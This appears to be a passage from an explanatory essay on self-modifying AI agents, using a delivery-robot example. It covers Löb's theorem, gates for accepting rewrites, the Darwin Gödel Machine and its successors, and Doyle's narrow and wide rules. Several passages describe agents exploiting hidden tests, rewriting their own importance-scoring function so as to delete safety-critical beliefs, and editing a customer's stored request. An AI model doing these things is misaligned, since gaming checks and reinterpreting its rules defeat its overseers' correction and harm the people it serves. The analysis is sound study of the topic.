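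Let g be the goal that the bike never enters a motorway, and suppose the robot takes an action b only if T proves b → g. It considers replacing itself with a faster robot that uses the same system T and follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, the old robot can prove that the successor will take b only if a proof of b → g exists. So for every action b the successor might take, the old robot knows

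□(b → g).

To approve the successor, the old robot needs b → g itself, which would follow from □(b → g) if T proved □(b → g) → (b → g). By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication only if it already proves b → g. The old robot would therefore have to prove in advance that each possible action of its successor was safe.

Requiring an agent to predict its successor's actions in detail would defeat the purpose of having a better successor. In a report that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They called this the *Vingean principle*. They did not expect real agents to act entirely on formal proofs, but they considered agents that do so the best available model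 of abstract reasoning about a successor.

The old robot can still check individual proofs despite this obstacle. If the successor submits a proof that a certain route avoids motorways, the old robot can verify each line and reach the same conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes approving a single action from delegating actions in general. To delegate, the first agent has to affirm that every judgement the second might ever make is correct. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the rewritten machine will prove later.

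### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is for each successor to use a weaker system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent can prove the consistency of its successor's theory if that theory proves strictly less than its own. But each agent in such a series can prove less than the one before, although the point of rewriting was to improve. If the robot starts with ten levels of trust and loses one at each rewrite, the tenth successor has none left and cannot justify an eleventh.

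An agent can also keep the right to act for itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests reducing the second agent to a theorem-proving assistant or, in a self-modifying machine, limiting which parts of the code it may rewrite. The robot could rewrite its route-search code as often as it liked, while a fixed checker examined every route before the bike set off. The robot would never need to trust a proof it hadn't seen, but it couldn't improve the checker, and each trip would have to wait for the check.

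Another approach adds an assumption from outside the system. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in the theorem prover HOL4. The method assumes that there is a *large cardinal*, an infinite set so large that the prover's ordinary axioms can't prove it exists. With this assumption, Fallenstein and Kumar could build a model of the prover's logic inside the logic itself and show that everything provable without the assumption is true. The agent has to accept the assumption without proof, and a successor that also uses it in proofs needs a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

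In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky presented Paul Christiano's approach, which replaces proof with probability. If the agent gives a sentence a probability strictly between two numbers, it can be certain that the probability lies between them. It can therefore know its own probabilities to any desired precision. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent can't be certain of exactly what it or its successor believes.

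An agent could also change its logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the logics most often used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid the problem, but an agent that uses them gives up some inferences the standard logics allow. *escaping the loebian obstacle*, an online essay, argues instead that an agent must already believe, outside its logic, that its logic is sound, and can also trust anyone else's proofs in the same logic. But this belief has to affect what the agent does. Once the agent uses it as a premise, it is reasoning in a stronger system, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too.

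An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel eventually, with no deadline, and each version can prove that its successor will get the parcel delivered. Every version then leaves the delivery to the next, and the parcel never arrives. This is called the *procrastination paradox*. A workshop summary, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, reports that existing proposals solve both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle but are "by no means satisfactory".

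More recent work no longer requires proof before an agent acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility, and defines one agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy before observing anything. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it. If utility depends only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The customers who gave more parcels to robots that *wanted* to be careful would break this assumption, because they reward a desire as well as the behaviour it causes.

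Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying. An agent that plans every response in one computation never has to trust a later decision, so the theorem does not address the Vingean principle. They proved a similar theorem for an agent that chooses its responses one at a time, but had to assume that its choices are well coordinated. Suppose the robot chooses a colour twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and one of each earns nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. It would do better to modify itself to always choose green. The theorem assumes that such cases don't arise. Demski and colleagues called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

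*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. For the robot, this could mean evidence that the new planner will work well enough for the next month, after which the robot would have to check again.

### No gate accepts all and only improvements

All these proposals use a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a rewrite. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. They prove that if a program's quality depends on its unlimited behaviour, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

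The proof constructs a rewrite that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate's decision is therefore wrong either way. No procedure can even reliably find one improvement in every list that contains any, because the list can include a rewrite of this kind. Randomising the gate doesn't help either, because a randomised gate that erred at most a third of the time could be converted into a perfect one, which the proof rules out.

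Because of this limit, a gate based on proof is incomplete, and it rejects everything it can't prove in the time available. Moser and colleagues identified another solution, which is to score each rewrite by running it for a fixed time. If the list of proposals is finite, the gate can try them all and be both sound and complete with respect to that score. But they also constructed a series of rewrites in which this score rises at every step while the true quality falls. Something similar could happen with the robot if each new planner handled one more test trip correctly but sent two trips outside the test the wrong way.

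Gates also make random errors, which accumulate over many rewrites. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) lets δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a harmful rewrite at step n, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a good one. The paper requires

Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition gives the gate some chance of never accepting a harmful rewrite, while the second lets improvement continue indefinitely. A constant error rate, however small, fails the first condition. If δₙ is always 1%, the gate has a 37% chance of stopping 100 harmful proposals in a row. If δₙ is 1%/n², the errors add up to less than 1.7% over any number of steps. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, but not so strict that it stops accepting improvements.

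### Agents that rewrite their own code and take a test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but they tested changes instead of requiring proof that they were beneficial. For example, nobody can prove that giving a coding agent another tool is beneficial, because the tool may help one language model and hinder another.

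The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four stages:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test and proposes a new feature.
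3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents improved their editing tool so that it could view and replace parts of a file. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The following table gives the percentage of problems that the starting agent and the best agent the system found each solved.

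| Best agent from | Tested on | Language model | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | not stated | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | not stated | 20.0 | 24.5 |

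Two control runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the starting agent did all the rewriting instead of the improved agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, so one bad rewrite made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

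The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems that the system used to compare agents, but it reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes problems that played no part in the selection. Most of the gain was real, but about a third of it disappeared. The transfer results are also mixed. They are good evidence that the SWE-bench agent had learned something general, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

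Zhang, Hu and colleagues held constant the language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, and could trace each change through the archive. They also assumed that an agent that programs better will be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for coding agents, because rewriting oneself is a programming task, but an agent that wrote better poems wouldn't be better at rewriting itself as a result.

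### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Ren and colleagues describe several systems in the same tradition. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, not just by its own score. This is closer to what a Gödel machine has to prove, since the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it makes possible. *Live-SWE-Agent* changes its own tools while solving a problem, without waiting for a new generation.

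*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than programming. The original system used a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next rewrite. In the new version, the agent that makes the rewrites can also rewrite its own code, so it can change how it looks for improvements. The agents added a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

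Although nobody had designed the new system specifically for programming, it gained about as much on Polyglot as the original. It did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing reward functions for simulated robots. Runs without self-improvement, or without the archive, made little or no progress. Agents transferred from these two tasks to grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems were still good at producing improved graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes rewrites, not from the part that did the earlier tasks. This transfer result is the best evidence so far that such a system can learn a general skill of self-improvement.

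But the designers again fixed the language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. *Hyperagents* says its results don't establish that improvement is unlimited or accelerating. An appendix reports preliminary attempts to let the system change how it chooses parents, but the agents never wrote their own test.

In other designs, a part that the agent cannot rewrite is a central feature. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) excludes the management of motivations from rewriting, because an agent that could change it might overstep its designers' limits. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit the software around its language model but not a protected kernel, which runs the tests and keeps the answers hidden. The kernel rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. If a rewrite's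 score improves suspiciously fast, the kernel holds the rewrite back until someone has reviewed it. A system that selects rewrites by their results can still pass a test without serving the test's purpose. *Infinity Machine* reports that agents could have exploited two of its hidden tests for a full round before anyone fixed them.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its tools and its method of searching for mathematical proofs, with a benchmark that gets harder as the agent improves. A solution counts only if a fixed, trusted version of the proof checker Lean accepts it. This guarantees that each accepted proof is correct, but the evidence that a rewrite improved the agent still comes from test scores.

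### Proof and test for the route planner

The robot could use either method on its new planner. To use proof, it first needs an exact specification, such as:

*For every map, vehicle, start and destination, any route that the planner returns connects the start to the destination and uses only roads that the map marks as open to that vehicle.*

Suppose the planner builds a route one road at a time, and adds a road only after checking that it joins the end of the route so far and is open to the vehicle. The empty route meets every requirement in the specification except reaching the destination, and the route still meets those requirements after each road is added. If the planner returns a route only when it reaches the destination, every route it returns is correct. This argument holds for every map, including maps of cities the robot has never visited.

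But a planner that never returns a route satisfies this specification too. The robot must also require the planner to find a route whenever one exists, and probably require that the route isn't much longer than necessary. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) points out that formal verification, unlike testing, guarantees that a program meets its full specification. Developers use verified software in cryptography, operating systems and compilers, but it remains rare elsewhere. Language models can now do much of the work of finding proofs, but a proof doesn't show whether the specification is missing a requirement.

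The robot can test the planner without a description of how it works. Suppose it tries the planner on 300 trips, chosen at random from the kind it usually makes, and every route is good. If the planner failed on 1% of such trips, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so the robot can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At 20 trips a day, the planner could still fail about once every five days, and the result is only weak evidence of how it would perform in a new city or with a different vehicle.

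The calculation also assumes that the robot tested only one planner. Suppose it writes 80 planners, each of which fails on 5% of trips, and keeps any that completes 50 test trips without failing. Each planner has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. If the planners fail independently of one another, at least one of the 80 will almost certainly pass. The robot needs to test any planner it keeps again, on trips it did not use in the selection.

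Tests on real roads can catch mistakes that the specification doesn't cover. A real ride would show that the bike is too slow uphill, or that the council has closed a cycle path that the map marks as open. Comparing the route with the same map would miss both. The robot should probably prove that the skill obeys the motorway rule, because one failure could be fatal, and measure speed on real trips. But the proof would rely on the map, so it wouldn't keep the bike off a motorway mislabelled as a cycle path.

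## Does an agent have to interpret its rules without reference to the outside world?

Suppose a mislabelled map leads the robot to send the bike onto a motorway. The robot has obeyed its motorway rule on a *narrow* interpretation, where the rule concerns only the robot's plan and its map, but has broken it on a *wide* interpretation, where the rule concerns the roads themselves. Doyle argued that an agent revising itself has to use the narrow interpretation.

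### Doyle's argument

Doyle stated the argument in a few lines of the 1991 essay. With the missing steps supplied from elsewhere in the essay, it runs as follows:

1. An adaptive agent revises its own state, and no programmer is there to do it instead.
2. When the agent interprets its self-specifications, it has only its current state to work with.
3. The same state can occur in different surroundings, so it doesn't settle what the surroundings are like.
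4. The agent therefore can't establish from its state whether it satisfies a rule about the outside world.
5. So it must interpret its self-specifications as rules about its own parts.

Doyle illustrates the difference with a soda machine that charges ten cents and takes five-cent and ten-cent coins. It has two states, S0 (no credit) and S5 (five cents of credit). A ten-cent coin in S0 produces a soda, and a five-cent coin moves the machine to S5. In S5, either coin produces a soda and returns the machine to S0, and a ten-cent coin also produces five cents in change.

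This description is wide because it mentions sodas. The machine only sends a signal that opens the jaws of the dispenser. If the rack is empty or jammed, no can falls, but the machine returns to S0 as it does after a sale. A narrow description replaces "dispenses a soda" with "sends the signal". A strictly narrow description would also avoid mentioning coins, since a metal disc of the right size and weight could have the same effect.

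Psychological rules also have narrow and wide versions. An example of a narrow rule is "if the agent desires a result and *believes* that a method achieves it, it desires to use the method". The wide version is "if the agent desires a result and a method *does* achieve it, it desires to use the method". The robot can follow the narrow rule by searching its state for the belief, but it would have to be omniscient about methods to follow the wide one. Doyle reserved wide rules for "ecological" theories, which describe how well an agent fits its surroundings.

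The 1988 report contains the materials for an exact definition. There, Doyle treats a possible world as a pair (S, E), where S is the agent's state and E is the state of its environment. Let P be the set of worlds that satisfy a rule, and let

i(P) = {S : (S, E) ∈ P for some E}.

The rule is narrow if P contains every world whose agent is in one of the states in i(P). In other words, once S is fixed, changing E doesn't affect whether the agent satisfies the rule. "Plan to drive only if you believe that the van works" is narrow, while "plan to drive only if the van works" is not.

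### Identical states in different surroundings

Step 3 has a long history in philosophy. Descartes observed that a dreamer can have the same experiences as someone awake. In 1975 Hilary Putnam extended the point from whether our thoughts are true to what they refer to. He imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on that planet could have been in the same internal state, even though "water" meant H₂O for one and XYZ for the other.

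*Methodological solipsism* is Putnam's name for the assumption that a genuine psychological state presupposes nothing except the person who is in it. He thought the assumption was restrictive and had a poor record. Ordinary jealousy, for example, requires that the rival exist, so a psychologist who accepts the assumption has to redefine jealousy to cover imaginary rivals.

Jerry Fodor adopted the name for a policy he defended in a 1980 paper, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He argued that if mental processes are computations, they can respond only to the form of a representation, roughly its shape, and not to its meaning or truth. He compared the senses to "oracles" that write on a computer's memory tape. The computer processes the same marks in the same way whether a working sense organ or a malicious demon at a typewriter wrote them.

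Fodor's example was a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated blocks and discussed them in English. Winograd had set up the program's memory as if the blocks existed, so all its beliefs were false, but this made no difference to how it ran. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The delivery robot could likewise satisfy all its narrow rules in a simulated city without delivering any parcels.

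*Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (Stich, 1978) defines a similar restriction, the *principle of autonomy*, which allows psychologists to explain behaviour only by properties that a person would share with an exact physical replica. This excludes knowledge, because a student who knows that there is no greatest prime number writes the same exam answer as one who believes it because somebody else guessed it. It also excludes many beliefs as people ordinarily describe them. If Stich believes that he has tasted a certain wine, a replica built a minute ago would say the same and be wrong.

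Replicas of people exist only in science fiction, but software is routinely copied. If an engineer copies the robot's state into a new robot, both will contain the component "I delivered the parcel to the museum", which is true of the first robot and false of the second. Stich concluded that what such replicas share has no truth value by itself and refers to nothing, so it may not count as a belief. Doyle similarly concluded that a strictly narrow psychology can mention only sentences in the agent's inner code, which may itself change over time, and not what those sentences mean to anyone else.

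The simplest example in Doyle's essay comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. On Monday, someone thinks "today is beautiful". On Tuesday, they can think the same thing about Monday with the words "yesterday was beautiful". But if they lose track of the days and think "yesterday was beautiful" on Wednesday, their thought is about Tuesday, even though they believe they are remembering Monday. They can't tell from their internal state which day they are thinking about.

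A narrow rule can be better than the wide one it replaces. Suppose the robot has the wide rule "retry the deliveries that failed yesterday", and somebody switches the robot off all Tuesday. On Wednesday it has nothing to retry, because no deliveries failed on Tuesday. With the narrow rule "retry the failures from the last day in the log", it would retry Monday's failed deliveries, which is presumably what the designer wanted.

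### Narrow rules that no program can check

A procedure is *effective* if a machine can carry it out step by step. According to Doyle, effective descriptions of machines are always narrow, but some narrow descriptions are not effective. For instance, "the robot's beliefs are consistent" is narrow because it refers only to the robot's beliefs. But if those beliefs are sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no program can decide in every case whether they are consistent.

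Doyle noted in 1988 that AI systems settle for something weaker than full logical consistency, such as checking that no sentence occurs together with its explicit negation. Other rules are computable but impractical, because a program may take far too long to satisfy them, for example when it looks for a grounded state.

Doyle chose "narrow" over "effective" because researchers often introduced self-specifications as ideals that their programs only approximated, as the reason maintenance system did when it searched for the closest grounded state. Fodor similarly pointed out that an operation can be formal, meaning that it ignores meaning, without being mechanical. Making a rule narrow therefore removes one obstacle to following it but doesn't guarantee that any program can follow it.

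### What the agent checks and what the rule is about

The weak point in Doyle's argument is the move from step 4, which concerns what the agent can use to check a rule, to step 5, which concerns what the rule is about. A nurse who must call a doctor if a patient has a fever can check only the thermometer, but the rule is still about the patient. If the thermometer turns out to be broken, the nurse should measure again with another one, even though the response to the first reading was correct.

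This difference matters to an agent that improves itself. Suppose the van has a self-test that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Under the narrow rule "believe that the van works only if the latest test found no fault", one test is enough, and the robot has no reason to run another. Under the wide rule "believe that the van works only if it does", the robot has a reason to run three tests and go with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

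3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

A defender of narrowness can reply that the designer could add the rule "run three tests", which is also narrow, and another rule to replace the test whenever the robot comes to believe a better one exists. This reply is right about the mechanism, because the interpreter can act only on what is in the robot's state. But these rules are improvements only because they make the robot's beliefs true more often. A robot that had the rules without that aim would have no basis for working out the next improvement itself.

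The argument also seems to prove too much. The robot's desire that a parcel reach the museum is about the museum, even though the robot has only its current state to work with in pursuing it. If step 2 requires a narrow interpretation of self-specifications, it requires one of this desire too. A strict follower of the 1991 essay could accept that, but then narrowness is not special to self-specifications.

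Doyle's 1988 report suggests a better distinction, between constitutive intentions, which concern only the agent's own structure, and *environmental* ones, which concern its surroundings or its relation to them. Doyle also calls an intention *problematic* if carrying it out requires thought. The interpreter enforces constitutive intentions at every step, so they have to be narrow. "Believe only what is true" would be environmental and problematic. The robot can't enforce it automatically, but it can work towards it, as it works towards delivering the parcel.

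Step 2 is also too strong if it means that the agent can never consult anything outside its state. The robot can look at the van again. Fodor's point about oracles still applies, since after looking, the robot has only a new reading. But the readings depend on the van, so a robot that wrongly believes the van works will usually get evidence against the belief when it tries to drive away. Sensors therefore let the robot satisfy a wide rule more often over time, even though it can't be certain at any one moment that it is satisfying the rule.

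An agent can also leave information in its surroundings. Suppose the robot puts red stickers on fragile parcels and has the rule "plan a slow route if the next parcel has a red sticker". Two robots in identical internal states can then make different plans because their next parcels differ. Doyle wrote in 1988 that the meaning of an attitude may depend on the environment, in which case the agent uses the environment as a store of information. He therefore declined to model the agent as an automaton whose current internal state alone determines which states can come next.

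Counting the stickers as part of the robot's state could save step 2 by making the rule narrow, but it wouldn't give the robot any better access to what the rule is about. Anyone in the depot can peel off a sticker, and the robot would learn of the change only by looking.

### Wide content in psychology

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that psychologists need wide descriptions too. In a 1979 example, a patient who has arthritis in several joints comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge imagined the same patient, with the same body and personal history, in a community that also uses the word "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There, the patient would express a different belief with the same words, and it could be true. The meaning of the robot's component "this parcel is fragile" could likewise depend on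 how its company uses "fragile".

In 1986 Burge applied the argument to David Marr's scientific theory of how the visual system works out the shapes of objects from patterns of light. Burge imagined a person with a visual state that thin shadows normally cause. Occasionally a crack of the same size causes it, and the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. In a world without such shadows, where cracks normally cause that state, the person would correctly see the crack as a crack. The person's body and computation are the same in both worlds, but the state represents different things. Burge concluded that Marr's theory describes visual states partly by their normal causes in the environment.

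Defenders of narrow psychology gave three main replies:

- **A broader content.** Gabriel Segal replied that the state represents the same thing in both worlds, namely a kind of thin dark mark that includes both shadows and cracks. The person who looks at the crack then makes no mistake in either world.
- **Mathematics first.** Frances Egan replied that the core of Marr's theory is a mathematical function from patterns of light to other patterns. Talk of edges and shadows only explains why computing this function is useful in a particular environment.
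- **Content as a function.** Fodor replied in 1987 that the two states cause the same behaviour, so psychologists should classify them together. He proposed that what they share is a function from surroundings to wide contents, much as the sentence "today is beautiful" yields a different claim each day. He later decided that psychology could do without this narrow content, because cases in which it comes apart from wide content are rare.

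Egan's reply fits Doyle's interpreter best, since a program that detects edges operates on numbers and would run identically in either world. But the wide description is still needed to explain why the program suits its surroundings, and an agent that rewrites its own vision program has to work out that explanation itself. Suppose the robot moves from the street to a depot with painted lines on the floor, and its edge detector treats every line as a kerb. The program still computes its function correctly. The robot can recognize that something needs repair only if it considers that the program was supposed to find kerbs.

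### Narrow substitutes for three rules

The disadvantage of narrow rules is clearest when a designer tries to replace a wide rule with a narrow one. In each environment E, a wide rule P permits the set of states P_E = {S : (S, E) ∈ P}. The robot doesn't know which environment it is in. The loosest narrow substitute permits every state that P permits in *some* environment, which is the set i(P) defined earlier, while the strictest permits only the states that P permits in *every* environment.

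| Wide rule | Loosest substitute | Strictest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Believe only what is true | Hold only beliefs that could all be true together | Hold no belief that could be false |
| Want what the customer wants | Want anything | No state qualifies |
| Plan only possible routes | Plan any route that some layout of streets would allow | Plan no route |

The second row assumes that the customer could want anything. Doyle used the loosest version to test constitutive intentions, and it is enough for them because they concern only the agent's structure. For wide rules, neither extreme is very useful. The first column would allow the robot to believe that its van is on the Moon, as long as its other beliefs were consistent with that. The second column would prevent it from delivering anything.

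A usable substitute has to refer to the robot's evidence:

| Wide rule | Usable substitute | Case where only the substitute holds |
|---|---|---|
| Believe only what is true | Believe only what sensor records support and no other record contradicts | A loose wire switches on the warning light of a van that works |
| Want what the customer wants | Want what the customer's latest stored message requests | The customer asked for home delivery but is now at work and would prefer to receive the parcel there |
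| Plan only possible routes | Use only roads that the map marks as open to the vehicle | A river flooded the underpass an hour ago |

The robot can also break a substitute while satisfying the original, for example by guessing correctly that an unmarked lane is open.

The three substitutes fail in different ways. The robot finds out about the flooded underpass when it gets there, and can then correct its map and turn back. The false belief that the van is broken may last longer. If the robot takes the bike whenever it holds this belief, it never tries the van and gets no evidence that the van works. A rule to retest vehicles occasionally would help.

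The second substitute is the most troubling, because a customer who is merely disappointed may never complain. The narrow rule also lets the robot resolve a disagreement between its desire and the stored message by editing the message instead of the desire. A change rule that forbids changing stored messages would block this, but the robot could still get the customer to send a different one. Even a perfect record of requests may not match what the customer wants, since people ask for things they turn out not to like.

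### The universe as a possible mind

Doyle defined a possible mind as any theory together with something that realises it narrowly. If the agent includes everything the theory describes, the theory refers to nothing outside the agent. Doyle accepted that this makes the whole universe a possible mind, with the laws of physics as its psychology. The US economy with a correct economic theory, *Hamlet* with an accurate analysis, and the natural numbers with the axioms of arithmetic are also possible minds under this definition.

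Doyle had "mixed" feelings about this and found its apparent intellectual imperialism distasteful. He argued that the breadth did no harm, because researchers could still distinguish interesting minds from pointless ones. He also argued that a general science of minds had to include trivial cases such as the drinks machine, much as group theory has to include its strangest groups. These defences are reasonable for a definition meant only to mark out a field of study. His third defence was that the mathematical structures of physics, computer programs and the constitutions of governments are all ideas in people's minds. This is weaker, because an idea in somebody's mind need not be a mind itself.

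Whether a rule is narrow depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. The rule "at most one robot may use the charging bay" is wide for each robot, because it refers to the others, but narrow for the fleet. Similarly, "plan to drive only if the van works" is wide for the robot but narrow for the robot and van together. Any rule becomes narrow if the boundary is wide enough, so one can infer little from a rule's narrowness about whether an agent can follow it.

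An interpreter may not have access to everything inside the agent's boundary. Doyle noted in 1988 that a group can be mistaken about its own members. If a fleet's central computer relies on radio reports of which robots are charging, and one robot's radio fails, the computer may send a second robot to an occupied bay. The charging rule is still narrow for the fleet, but the computer has only the last message it received. For self-specification, it is therefore more useful to draw the boundary around whatever the interpreter can read and change directly.

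## What fixes the meaning of the rules when their interpreter changes too?

An agent that can rewrite its interpreter can change what a rule requires without changing the rule. Suppose the robot's memory is nearly full, and it has the change rule "keep every important belief". A function in its state gives each belief a score from 0 to 10, and a belief counts as important if it scores at least 5. The original function estimates how much harm the robot could do by forgetting the belief. The robot considers two replacements. The *usage version* is quicker to compute and counts how often the robot used the belief in the past month. The *closure version* is the same as the original, but gives 0 to any belief about a place that has closed.

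| Belief | Original | Usage version | Closure version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canal bridge can carry three tonnes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The door code of the old depot, which closed last year, is 4471 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The café on Mill Lane opens at eight | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the robot replaces the function with the usage version and keeps all its beliefs, which the rule allows. The usage version is now part of the present state, so in the next step the robot may delete anything that scores below 5. It deletes the bridge's weight limit and keeps the café's opening time. Both steps satisfy the rule, and its wording hasn't changed, but next month the robot may drive an overloaded van onto the bridge.

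The robot broke its rule by the original scores but not by the new ones. Neither standard is satisfactory, because the closure version also leads the robot to delete the door code, which the original protected, and that deletion looks like a correction. The original function counts both deletions as violations, while each new version permits the one it led to. A good account of what the rule means should prohibit the loss of the weight limit and allow the loss of the door code.

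A designer could add a change rule that forbids replacing the function, but this would also rule out the closure version. The robot might still get the effect of the usage version by rewriting procedures that the function probably calls, such as one that estimates harm.

The robot changed its rule if the function is part of the rule, but it obeyed an unchanged rule if the function is only data that the rule refers to. Brian Cantwell Smith points out in *Computational Reflections* that nothing in a computer's memory determines where the program ends and the data begins. Suppose we call one part of the memory "program" and the rest "data". Changing either part alone can change what the computer does. People describe one case as the same program with new data and the other as a new program with the same data, but the bit patterns don't make either description more correct.

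### When the inner language changes

Doyle described a more general form of this problem in 1991. If the agent's inner code changes as the agent develops, a sentence it stored long ago may play a different role or may no longer belong to the code. Suppose the robot stored "limit 3" for the canal bridge when its code expressed weights in tonnes. If an update changes the unit to hundreds of kilograms, the same record means 300 kilograms, and the robot won't take even an empty van across.

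According to Doyle, an agent either rephrases its memories whenever its code changes or loses the ability to interpret them. Doyle found the second possibility attractive as an account of people because it fits theories like Jean Piaget's, in which a child's way of understanding the world changes radically. Adults may remember so little of early childhood because they can no longer interpret their memories of it.

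For a machine, rephrasing is the obvious choice, and programmers do it routinely when they change a database's format. The robot would replace "limit 3" with "limit 30". But it needs a correct translation from the old code to the new one. If it has lost track of which unit it used before, it can't find the mistake by inspecting the record, because "limit 3" is also valid in the new code.

A changing code also undermines general laws of psychology. Even the narrow law about desiring a method that one believes will work refers to the agent's desires, and those are an interpretation of its code. A strictly narrow version must have the form "if agent A now contains sentences S1 and S2, A adopts sentence S3", with the actual sentences written out. Since another robot may use a different code, and the same robot may use a different one tomorrow, the law becomes a separate list of rules for each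 agent at each moment.

Doyle admitted that this seemed to defeat the purpose of describing minds by how they function, which was to find laws that apply to both people and machines. A universal inner language would solve the problem, but Doyle thought it implausible that every species of agent would need exactly the same one. A theory could perhaps describe what the languages of one species have in common, but Doyle had no such theory.

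Self-specifications face the same difficulty. A rule such as "keep every important belief" can't guide a change to the robot's code if the rule's meaning changes whenever the code does.

### Whatever seems right is right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein presented the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because any course of action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation (section 201). The usage version is such an interpretation, since it allows deleting the weight limit to count as following "keep every important belief".

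Section 258 describes a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever they have a certain sensation. They have no definition of S and only their own impression to judge whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. Wittgenstein objects that whatever seems right to the diarist will then be right, so it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. A robot that always judges its deletions by its present function is in the same position, because it can't break the rule and so can't meaningfully be said to obey it.

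The diarist might try to check one memory against another. In section 265, Wittgenstein considers someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. This helps only if the picture is correct. Otherwise, he writes, it is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reports is true. Running the usage version twice is equally pointless. Keeping a copy of the original function would be more useful, because comparing the two functions would show that the scores had changed. But the comparison would also show this for the closure version, and it wouldn't show which function to trust.

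Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). A sceptic suggests that someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has always meant "quus" by "plus", where "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both meanings. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, and argues that nothing in their past behaviour or their mind does. Similarly, all the robot's scores before the rewrite fit both "harmful to forget" and "harmful to forget until the rewrite, and often used after it".

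In the solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, a community counts someone as following a rule if their answers agree with everyone else's. A fleet of robots could compare importance scores in this way and identify a single robot that had adopted the usage version. But they would find nothing wrong if a software update had installed the usage version on all of them.

A machine's code determines what it will do without anyone having to interpret it, but machines still have this problem. The code of the usage version determines that the robot will delete the weight limit, but not whether deleting it is a mistake.

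### Who runs the interpreter?

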